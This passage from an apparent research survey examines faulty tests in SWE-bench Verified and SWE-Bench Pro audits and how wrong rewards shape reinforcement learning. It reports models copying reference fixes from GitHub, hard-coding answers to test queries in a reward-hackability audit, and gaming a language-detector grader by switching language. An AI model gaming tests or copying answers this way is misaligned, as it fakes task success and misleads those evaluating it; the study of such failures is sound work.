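OpenAI says that its filter is probably "overzealous", but accepts losing some good tasks to be more confident in the rest. This was sensible because it had about 1,700 tasks to choose from and needed only 500. Discarding a task after one objection works less well for someone who needs every usable task, for example as training data.

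The strict rule still let some faulty tests through, because three people can miss the same fault. The Zhejiang researchers reviewed the roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three annotators had accepted and removed 148 (22%), mainly because the tests required an exact error message that the description didn't give. OpenAI had specifically told annotators to look for this fault.

All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from that group of 660. If the 148 are spread evenly through the group, about 110 of the tasks in Verified have the same fault. Some of these can still be solved, because a solver can sometimes copy the wording of a similar message elsewhere in the code. A model may also have seen the original fix in its training data, which is likely to include these public projects.

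An early check of Verified produced a lower figure. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 and judged 14 invalid because of unclear descriptions or overly restrictive tests. If the same rate holds for all the unsolved tasks, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two submissions had solved, the figure is 10%. Their final estimate was 5% to 10%. They judged strictly, counting one task as invalid because the issue mentioned only negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. But they didn't inspect any task that a submission had solved, so they would have missed tests that reject most correct patches but accept one with a lucky or remembered message. Audits in 2026 examined the remaining tests more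 closely.

### A separate review of SWE-bench Lite

While OpenAI was running its project, another team reached a similar conclusion about SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that the benchmark's makers chose to be cheaper to run and more self-contained. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents a harness in which a model follows fixed steps: it finds the faulty code, writes several patches, and picks one. To understand their results, the team also read the description and reference solution of every task in Lite.

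They found that 10.0% of the descriptions lacked necessary information, such as the name of a new function or the text of an error message. Another 5.0% proposed a solution that differed from the one the maintainers adopted, so an agent that followed the user's advice could fail. The description contained the exact patch in 4.3% of tasks. They removed all three groups, which left 249 tasks.

The 10.0% is much lower than OpenAI's 38.3% for descriptions, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Lite's makers had already tried to filter out such tasks, and Xia and colleagues did not use OpenAI's rule of discarding a task whenever one of three people objected.

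Their filter also changed scores much less. With GPT-4o, Agentless went from 32.0% to 33.7%, and the best system in their comparison went from 43.0% to 45.8%. One reason is that they removed tasks whose descriptions contained the exact patch, along with unfair tasks. The best system had solved 15 of the 51 removed tasks. At most 13 of those 15 can have contained the exact patch, so it solved at least two despite incomplete or misleading descriptions.

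### GPT-4o before and after the filter

OpenAI tested GPT-4o, its model from May 2024, on the filtered benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, with several harnesses. GPT-4o did best with Agentless, solving 33.2% of Verified compared with 16% of the original benchmark. These figures depend on the harness as well as the model. Brand and Denain cite 23% on Verified for GPT-4o with the SWE-agent harness, and Xia and colleagues report 38.8% with Agentless.

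The two scores also allow a rough estimate of GPT-4o's success rate on the removed tasks. Verified represents the 31.7% of tasks that survived the filter. At a success rate of 33.2%, those tasks contribute 10.5 of the 16 percentage points GPT-4o scored on the original benchmark. The other 5.5 points must come from the removed 68.3%, so GPT-4o solved about 8% of those. This assumes that the tasks in Verified are typical of all those that survived, which is nearly true because OpenAI used 500 of about 539.

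So about a third of GPT-4o's successes on the original benchmark were on tasks of the kind that OpenAI removed. Many of those tasks were therefore solvable, which supports OpenAI's view that the filter was too strict. But GPT-4o's success rate on them was only 8%, about a quarter of its 33.2% rate on the tasks OpenAI kept. If the removed tasks were otherwise no harder, their faults prevented about three quarters of the successes the model would have had on them. They probably were harder, so the faults probably prevented a smaller share.

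Filtering a benchmark can raise a model's score by removing either impossible tasks or hard ones. Suppose a model solves 30% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, so it scores 17.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. Removing hard tasks until 90% of the remaining tasks are easy raises the score to 27.5%, but the model's success rate at each level stays the same. If instead half the tasks at each level were impossible, removing those would double the success rates to 60% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones.

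To check its filter, OpenAI grouped the tasks into difficulty levels by the annotators' time estimates and compared success rates within each level, averaged over all the harnesses. From the original benchmark to Lite, the rates within each level barely changed, so Lite's higher scores came from its easier mix of tasks. From the original to Verified, the rates within the levels rose, most clearly in the two easiest, which have the most tasks. This would be expected if the filter had removed impossible tasks.

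A calculation from the published shares points the same way. Annotators expected 77.8% of the original tasks to take less than an hour, compared with 91% of those in Verified. The shift between these two groups would matter most if GPT-4o solved none of the longer tasks. It would then have solved 20.6% of the shorter ones in the original benchmark, and the same rate in Verified would give a score of 18.7%. The shift therefore explains at most 2.7 of the 17.2 points gained. (The mix of tasks within the under-an-hour group may also have changed, which this calculation ignores.)

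The time estimates are coarse, though, and the remaining tasks may be easier than the removed ones at the same level. Among the tasks on which all three annotators agreed, after the Zhejiang researchers' corrections, the reference solution changes an average of 14 lines where the tests are acceptable and 78 where they are not. A larger change gives a test writer more new names and messages to check and a model more to get wrong. Some of the rise within each level may therefore come from easier tasks rather than fairer tests. Separating the two would require running the same correct patches against the original and repaired tests.

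## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro in 2026: audits of the tests that remained

By February 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, only 6 points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI, which had selected the benchmark's 500 tasks in 2024, investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tests.

### The tasks that o3 kept failing

The audit covered 138 tasks that o3, one of OpenAI's older reasoning models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks, which is 82 of the 138:

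| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-specific tests | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour the description never mentions | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a good model often failed. A model will often fail a task if its tests reject most correct patches, so the sample was bound to include such tasks. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a lower bound if the engineers were right, since they didn't review the other 362. The tests for those 362 accept what o3 usually writes, but they may reject other correct solutions.

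OpenAI's summary says all 82 tasks have tests that reject correct patches. Its breakdown doesn't explain the seven in the last row, so 75 tasks, or 15% of the benchmark, is a safer count.

If no model could pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the leading model's score. Models did pass some of them, and how they did so became OpenAI's second complaint about the benchmark.

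### A missing function name and two missing issues

OpenAI's example of an over-specific test is pylint-4551. The issue concerns pyreverse, a part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program's classes. Pyreverse ignored Python's type hints, which state what kind of value a variable should hold. The user gives a small class in which `a` should be a string and asks for a diagram that shows "something like" `a : String`.

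A solver could make pyreverse read the hint at the point where it writes the label. The maintainers instead wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports it:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The import fails without that function, so a patch that draws the right diagram gets the same result as one that does nothing. A fairer test would run pyreverse on the user's class, look for the type in the diagram, and accept both `String` and `str`, since the user didn't insist on either.

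The example of a wide test is sympy-18199. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The user points out that it misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For instance, 0 is a solution when *a* = 17², *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, because 17 divides both 0⁵ and 17². A solver can fix this by adding 0 to the answers whenever *p* divides *a*.

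But the original pull request resolved three issues, and the task description contains only this one. The pull request also made the function work when *p* is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers, which takes much more work. The equation *x*² = 1 has at most two solutions for a prime *p*, but four for *p* = 8 (1, 3, 5 and 7). A general method has to factor *p*, solve the equation for each prime power and combine the results. The hidden tests cover all three issues, and OpenAI often saw models fix the one in the description and fail the tests for the other two.

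These tasks need different repairs. In the sympy task, the tests require sensible behaviour that the description doesn't specify. Maintainers can remove the tests for the other two issues or add those issues to the description, which makes the task harder. Adding `get_annotation` to the pylint description would also make that task fair, but it would reveal part of the maintainers' design.

### Passing the test from memory

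The task in django-14725 is to let programmers make web forms that can edit existing records but not create new ones. The tests use a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require. A solution that called the option `allow_new` could work just as well but would fail the tests.

GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, passed. In its reasoning, it recalled that Django might have added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and it then implemented one. Django's public release notes list the parameter under version 4.1.

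GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. Two equally good programming models can both pass tests that accept any correct patch, but if the tests require an unstated name, a model that remembers the original fix from training has a large advantage. A rise in scores can therefore partly reflect what was in the training data.

OpenAI also looked for memorised fixes directly. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference solution and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Given only one task's identifier, Gemini produced the fix's new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Because GPT-5 had the answers, it could have revealed some of them, so OpenAI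 had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks.

OpenAI published examples from this experiment but no rate, so it is unclear how many of the 31 solutions came from memory. A model can also guess a name or infer it from similar code nearby. OpenAI nevertheless stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), published two weeks later, still treated rejection by the tests as reliable. Maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests, and METR assumed they would have rejected every patch that failed. METR called this assumption, which rules out false rejection, "fairly reasonable", but OpenAI's audit makes it doubtful. If maintainers would have accepted some of the failed patches, METR's overall acceptance rates are too low.

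### Regrading rejected patches

OpenAI's engineers looked for faulty tests by reviewing tasks. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) took patches that had failed the original tests and ran looser tests on them.

Aggarwal and Hu first looked for over-specific tests. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and fail-to-pass tests without seeing the reference solution. The models scored the tests from 1, if they check only what the description specifies, to 4, if they check how the programmer wrote the fix. A score of 3 means the tests accept only one of several valid results, such as an exact message. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task if both models gave its tests at least a 3. On 206 tasks where the correct label was known, this method caught 89% of the over-specific cases and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

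It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. If the error rates on the 206 tasks held for the whole benchmark, the true share would be almost the same, about 22.5%. The 206 were fairly clear cases, so the method is probably less accurate on borderline ones. The count of 117 is also close to the estimate of about 110 from the Zhejiang researchers' review.

One flagged task, django-16667, concerns a date widget that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The tests require the widget to return the string "0-0-0", which appears nowhere in the issue. A patch that returned what the user typed, as the widget already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

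The method flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved. One would expect this pattern if over-specific tests cause many of the failures, and it shows how much OpenAI's choice of hard tasks raised the 59.4% figure.

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests. A looser test still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the reference solution and the patches that had already passed. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, all from the top 30 submissions. Of these, 1,331 (61%) passed the looser tests.

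Some of those patches are probably wrong, because loosening a test lets more patches through even if the original test was fair. Aggarwal and Hu measured this by having the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. They inspected a few patches from each, and in four tasks these fixed the reported case but missed a related one. They did not review the 1,331 patches systematically.

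These figures suggest that the tests for the flagged tasks rejected roughly 39% to 55% of correct patches. The 30 submissions made 3,510 attempts at the 117 tasks, and the original tests accepted 1,076. If all of those and the 1,331 that passed later were correct, the false rejection rate was 55%. Subtracting 29 percentage points from the 61%, as a crude allowance for looser tests, leaves about 700 wrongly rejected patches and a rate of 39%.

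Counting all 1,331 as solutions would raise scores by up to 12 points and change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper bounds.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where it reports its own runs, but still cites its earlier error estimate of 5% to 10%. The 2026 audits suggest this is too low. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, for example because a test needs the network. At least one earlier run had solved 11 of the 16, so the environment can make a solvable task look unsolvable.

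### SWE-Bench Pro's first audits

OpenAI recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The tests still come from the original code changes, but each task has a longer, human-written description that lists the requirements and any new interfaces. In principle, this solves the problem of unstated names like `get_annotation`, since the description can include them.

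The day after OpenAI's announcement, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. It found that the tests were often too lenient and in many cases barely checked the requested behaviour. But at least one test rejected correct code. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, an operator called `isnotoneof` should return true if a value is absent from a list. The test looks for 3 in the list 5, 3.14159, 4 and wrongly expects false. The original programmers had made `isnotoneof` work exactly like `isoneof`, and the benchmark kept the tests from before they fixed it.

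A reader who had audited the whole set replied that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, because they were ambiguous or because the tests required details such as exact class names. The reader had reported this to the benchmark's repository and received no answer.

### OpenAI's second audit

By July 2026, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. An automatic filter checked the descriptions, tests and model attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

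In the first review, agents examined each task several times. They had access to its codebase, so they could run tests and check whether the project's conventions settled an apparent ambiguity. A researcher read their findings and made the final decision. In the second review, five engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's findings.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
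| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Main fault is low-coverage tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Main fault is something else | 23.3% | 24.7% |

OpenAI summarises the two results by saying that about 30% of tasks are broken. That figure combines faults that have opposite effects on scores. Low-coverage tests can accept an incomplete patch. The other main categories are overly strict tests, descriptions that omit something the tests require, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. All three can cause the tests to reject a patch that is correct or that follows the instructions.

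The last row of the table comes from subtracting the low-coverage tasks. The two reviews differed by almost 7 points overall but by less than 2 on the remaining faults. So about a quarter of the tasks seem to have had faults that could cause false rejection. This split is rough, because many tasks had several faults and the engineers often chose more than one label. Their categories matched the agents' in 74% of cases. The filter may also have missed some faulty tasks, since neither review covered the other 445. Aggarwal and Hu's method, applied to all 731 tasks, flagged 258 (35%) for over-specific tests alone, but they had no known-sound tasks from this benchmark on which to measure false alarms.

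OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

The 80.3% score means the best model solved about 587 tasks, but the agents' review found only about 561 tasks without tests that reject correct code. The model must therefore have passed at least about 26 tasks that had such tests. Some of these tests probably reject only unusual solutions, which would partly explain how it passed. A model could also pass an over-specific test by copying the reference solution.

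*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed only 237 of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Like a remembered fix, a copied one contains every name and message that the task description leaves out.

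### Datacurve's estimate

Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, audited SWE-Bench Pro. It sampled 30 tasks, ran ten agent configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the task. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that the tests gave a wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts.

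Datacurve's error figures are 24% for false rejection and 8.5% for false acceptance. One account of the audit describes the first as a share of correct solutions and the second as a share of incorrect ones. The overall error rate would then lie between 8.5% and 24%, so it could not be a third. If both figures are instead shares of all attempts, they add up to about a third, but the share of correct solutions rejected would be higher than 24%. For example, if half of all attempts were correct, that share would be 48%.

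Datacurve's evidence is weaker than OpenAI's because it depends on one model's verdicts on 30 tasks and because Datacurve benefits if a rival benchmark looks bad. Still, it also suggests that false rejection was common.

### The makers' repaired version

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is in effect the makers' reply, as Da also worked on the original. Dan and colleagues had language models audit every task, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the problems they found. The new version has 642 tasks. The makers repaired 391 of the original 731 and discarded 89:

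| Fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 | Rejects correct code |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Rejects correct code |
| Grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Rejects correct code |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Accepts wrong code |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Makes the task easier |
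| Other | 15 | 6 | None in particular |

The total of 480 tasks, or 66%, may be higher than the number that wrongly rejected patches, because many of the 228 repairs to grading software may have replaced settings that did no harm. Most of these repairs changed which tests the software runs or how it reads their results. The first two rows, which are closer to what OpenAI was looking for, contain 156 tasks, or 21.3% of the original set, slightly less than the quarter in OpenAI's audit.

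Some of the grading faults caused patches to be rejected in practice. In one flipt task, every correct patch has to edit a settings file that the hidden tests also change. The old grading software tried to apply its changes on top of the agent's, failed, and marked the patch wrong. Faults of this kind caused 44 failed runs by two models. The new software restores the file before applying its changes, and none of those runs now fail for that reason.

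A task from vuls, a security scanner, shows how the makers repaired instructions. The scanner has to list the applications installed on a Mac. If it can't read an application's name, it should use the name of its folder. For a folder called `Sample.app`, agents reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expects `Sample`. The makers added a sentence to the instructions saying to remove the `.app` ending, and all five systems they tried then solved the task, which none had solved before. They followed up 27 such repairs. Every earlier system had failed 18 of those tasks, and the leading systems now all solve 15 of the 18.

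### Changing the instructions or the test

When a hidden test checked behaviour that the instructions left out, V2 added the requirement to the instructions. When a test checked how the programmers happened to write the fix, V2 discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution. V2 never edited a hidden test to match the instructions, whereas Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often loosened the tests.

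Both approaches reduce false rejection, but loosening a test can let wrong patches through. One of Aggarwal and Hu's loosened pylint tests accepts any absolute path that contains the word "pylint", even `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to accept. Adding to the instructions keeps the test strict but gives the agent fewer decisions to make. The LessWrong audit found long lists of requirements in the original SWE-Bench Pro, including details that no test checked, and called this "requirements inflation".

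To check a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a patch from the new instructions. The makers kept the repair only if that patch passed. This is a much better check than running the reference solution, which passes even over-specific tests. But it involves only one alternative patch, so a test that rejects a minority of correct patches could easily go undetected.

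Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in V2 and failed four, so the tests can have wrongly rejected its patches on at most four tasks. The model may have recalled some fixes from training, since the public fixes are older than the models and blocking network access doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

Leaving the tests unchanged also left some of them too lenient. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to pass V2's tests without properly solving the tasks. It succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. In one, it hard-coded answers to the tests' 16 queries instead of writing a program that could handle any query. The models in the V2 results were not trying to do this, so the finding doesn't mean that 23% of their passes are wrong.

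V2 lets agents reach only their own model over the network, but restores network access for grading because 32 tasks download files then. This should prevent most of the false rejections that Ding and colleagues saw when an offline grader had only the packages the reference solution needed.

Zheng, Shang and colleagues made a smaller repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the team collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks and revised 102 of them, including 75 with overly narrow tests. The team checked its revisions by having models attempt the tasks. This is cheaper than hiring a second engineer, but a model that has memorized the original fix could pass even if the instructions were still incomplete.

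### Testing through the public interface

Benchmark makers can avoid many of these faults by testing a program the way its users would use it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, bases the instructions and tests for each step on a source that exists independently of the benchmark. For example, a test may compare a program's output with that of sqlite3, a widely used database program. The agent can choose any internal design because the tests check only documented behaviour. Reviewers also confirm that every tested behaviour either appears in the instructions or follows from the source.

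This would work well for pylint-4551, where a test can check the finished diagram. It wouldn't be enough for django-14725, because `edit_only` is part of the public interface and a test has to refer to the option by name. In such cases the instructions have to give the name. For the scikit-learn task from the 2024 review, the agent could not have learned what the maintainers wanted from any existing document.

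### Repair tests written by language models

Writing better tests takes a lot of skilled work, and leaving it to language models can introduce new errors. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi warn that tests written by models to repair faulty suites "were defective 61.9% of the time" and rejected the reference solution, replacing false acceptance with false rejection.

Rajan wanted to make lenient tests stricter, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to write 111 new tests, each meant to reject a particular bad patch, for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Rajan ran every test on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed.

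The figure is a share of tests that one fairly old model wrote for a handful of tasks from two projects, and it may not apply to newer models. The 65 tests never rejected anyone's work, because Rajan's procedure discarded them. In a separate run without this safeguard, he examined six tests that a model judge had approved even though the reference solution failed them. Each contained a plain mistake, such as importing from the wrong place or asserting the opposite of the documented behaviour.

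Without a check, a correct patch would pass three such tests only 5.5% of the time if the tests failed independently.

Running new tests on the reference solution catches these mistakes cheaply, but it can't detect over-specific tests.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a stricter check, used to repair SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. The researchers had language models write several patches for each task and label the ones that passed the old tests but were wrong. They kept a new test only if it accepted the reference solution and every patch without that label. This left 493 new tests across 143 tasks. The check would probably reject a test that demanded one particular name, as long as at least one correct patch used a different name.

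The check depends on correct labels. Two of the researchers, who did not know the models' verdicts, reviewed 15 patches that the models had labeled incorrect. One agreed with the models on 10 patches and the other on 12. If the models had mislabeled the remaining three to five, a new test written to reject one of those patches would reject correct code.

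## Experiments with injected errors: how a wrong rejection changes what a model learns

Developers also train models on tests with these faults. The effect of a wrong rejection is hard to see in ordinary training because nobody knows the right verdict on every attempt. Researchers have taken tasks with a reliable grader, deliberately changed some of its verdicts, and compared a model trained on the changed verdicts with one trained on the originals.

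### Eight attempts at one problem

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that the Chinese developer DeepSeek popularized, or a close variant. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the grader gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

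Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and four are correct. With a reliable grader, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so correct attempts get +1 and wrong ones get −1. Now suppose the tests wrongly reject one of the correct programs. The mean falls to 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation falls to √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. The rejected program gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77, and the three accepted ones get about +1.29.

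The rejected program now has the same advantage as the four wrong ones. If it used a different algorithm from the three accepted programs, training makes that algorithm less likely. Training still makes correct programs more likely overall, because the three accepted ones get a larger advantage than before.

The effect depends on how many attempts are correct:

| Correct attempts out of eight | Verdicts | Accepted attempts get | Rejected attempts get |
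| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | All right | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | One correct program rejected | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 1 | All right | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 | The correct program rejected | (none accepted) | 0 |
| 8 | All right | 0 | (none rejected) |
| 8 | One correct program rejected | +0.38 | −2.65 |

When a model always solves an easy problem, training on it with a reliable grader doesn't change the model, but a single wrong rejection pushes the model strongly away from a correct program. If only one attempt at a hard problem is correct, wrongly rejecting it removes the only success the model could have learned from.

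### Problems with no accepted attempt

If the tests reject all four correct programs, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage. (Software adds a small number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The problem then gives no gradient, so it does not change the model. The training software cannot distinguish this group from one where every attempt was wrong. DAPO, a common variant of GRPO, filters out groups where all attempts got the same reward, so a problem with a bad enough test suite can drop out of training without anyone noticing.

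Random rejections are most likely to leave a problem with no accepted program when the problem is hard, because few of the model's attempts are correct. If the tests independently reject each correct program with a probability of one half, they reject every correct program in 1 out of 16 groups that contain four, but in 1 out of 2 groups that contain only one. An over-specific test's verdicts on the attempts are linked. If it requires a function name that the model never uses, it rejects all the correct programs, however many there are.

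A false acceptance in such a group makes matters worse, because training then teaches the wrong solution. If the tests reject all four correct programs and accept one wrong one, the wrong program gets +2.65 and the correct ones get −0.38.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose the grader makes its errors at random, with fixed rates. A correct program then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false rejection rate, and a wrong program earns the false acceptance rate. The difference is

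J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

Statisticians call this Youden's index (J). It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts or rejects programs at random. The test suite in the earlier table of 200 programs has a J of 0.70. For the CodeContests problems with mass rejections, J is between −0.1 and 0.1.

Subtracting the group mean does not change J, the difference in average reward between correct and wrong programs, but dividing by the standard deviation σ turns it into J/σ. In the group with one wrong rejection out of four, J is 0.75 and σ is 0.484, which gives 1.55. This matches the advantages, which average +0.77 for the correct programs and −0.77 for the wrong ones. With a reliable grader, the difference was 2.

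Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this result to predict the course of training. Let *p* be the probability that the model's attempt at a problem is wrong, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In their simplest model, *p* changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · *p*² · (1 − *p*)².

Every factor except J is positive, so wrong attempts die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. A smaller positive J leads to the same end point more slowly, and Rad and colleagues estimate that training at J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps. Their title refers to this effect of random errors, which change the rate of learning but not its fate. The formula also gives no change when *p* is exactly 1, so a model that never solves a problem cannot learn it this way.

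### Random errors on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with about 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem, and flipped verdicts at random. Each run lasted 1,410 steps. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the share was about 12.8%.

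| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved whenever J was positive, barely changed at zero and lost nearly all its ability at −0.1. When the tests rejected 70% of correct programs, it still gained 3.2 points, instead of 8.0. These runs support the prediction that the sign of J determines whether the model improves or gets worse, but they are too short to show whether the slower runs would eventually have caught up. Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

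At J = 0.3, false rejections did less harm than false acceptances. Rad and colleagues say this agrees with their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply the opposite. In them, accuracy approaches 100% faster at the end of training when there are no false rejections.

A simpler explanation is that the model was usually wrong. Only 12.8% of its programs were correct at the start, so a false rejection rate of 70% produced a wrong verdict on about 9% of all attempts, while a false acceptance rate of 70% produced one on about 61%. If that explains the result, the order could reverse for a model that is usually right, because there would be much more correct code to reject. The difference of 1.4 points is also only about eight problems out of 594, which is too small to treat as a general rule.

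### Random and systematic errors on decimal sums

Real tests rarely make errors at random. The test that stores only 1 and 9 for the pair problem, for example, rejects the one-pass solution every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors with systematic ones. In the paper, errors are random if every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected and every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, whatever the question. Systematic errors depend on some property of the question or answer, such as a format or a keyword. The rate of random errors stays constant during training, but the rate of systematic errors can rise or fall as the model learns to trigger or avoid them.

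The experiments used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can calculate the right answer to each, which made it possible to track the model's true accuracy alongside the faulty rewards. Two models, Qwen3-1.7B and the larger OLMo3-7B, trained for 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 new sums per step.

In one run with a systematic error, the grader rejected every correct answer that contained `\[`, which opens a formula in the typesetting language LaTeX. Models trained with a reliable grader used this mark more than any other formatting pattern. In another run, the grader rejected every correct answer that lacked `\[`. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

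| Grader during training | Qwen | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects answers with the mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects answers without the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
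| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the grader rejected answers with the mark, both models first stopped writing it and then learned to add. They finished within half a point of the models trained with a reliable grader. OLMo did better than when the grader randomly rejected 20% of correct answers, probably because it could avoid the systematic rejections by changing its format but could do nothing to reduce the random ones.

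Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors and systematic false rejections delay learning but lead to a similar final accuracy. This fits Qwen better than OLMo, which lost 13.5 points when the grader rejected half of its correct answers at random. OLMo also lost about 9 points when the grader rejected answers without the mark, and the paper doesn't explain why this was so much worse than rejecting answers with it. OLMo might have caught up with more than 500 training steps, but it was still worse when training ended.

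OLMo also lost more from random false rejections at a 50% rate than from random false acceptances at the same rate, the opposite of the result on Python problems. False rejections may have hurt OLMo more because it was usually right by the end of training, so they produced more wrong verdicts. At 90% accuracy, a 50% false rejection rate affects 45% of attempts, while a 50% false acceptance rate affects 5%. But Qwen lost slightly more from false acceptances, so the number of wrong verdicts can't fully explain the results.

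### Answers in Chinese

In a more extreme test, the grader rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. At first it rejected almost everything, and learning took longer to start than with the formatting rules. Once a few correct answers were accepted, both models learned to produce more like them. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which the detector failed to classify as English.

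Both models got better at the sums, so measuring accuracy alone would show only a delay and miss the change in how they answer. That change matters to anyone who wants a readable answer in English. A test suite could have a similar effect on code. A model trained on the faulty test for the pair problem might start using the slower method on other problems too, though none of these experiments tested that.

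The models could escape only because the grader accepted some correct answers. Egashira and colleagues argue that if a grader rejects every answer from a whole domain, training on that domain can at best reach a plateau, because there is nothing to learn from. They did not run this experiment, but the conclusion follows directly from the formula for the advantage. A programming problem whose tests reject every correct program is a small example of such a domain. The section "Tests that no correct solution can pass" separately covers what a model does with tests it can pass only by cheating.

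### Why false acceptances can do more damage

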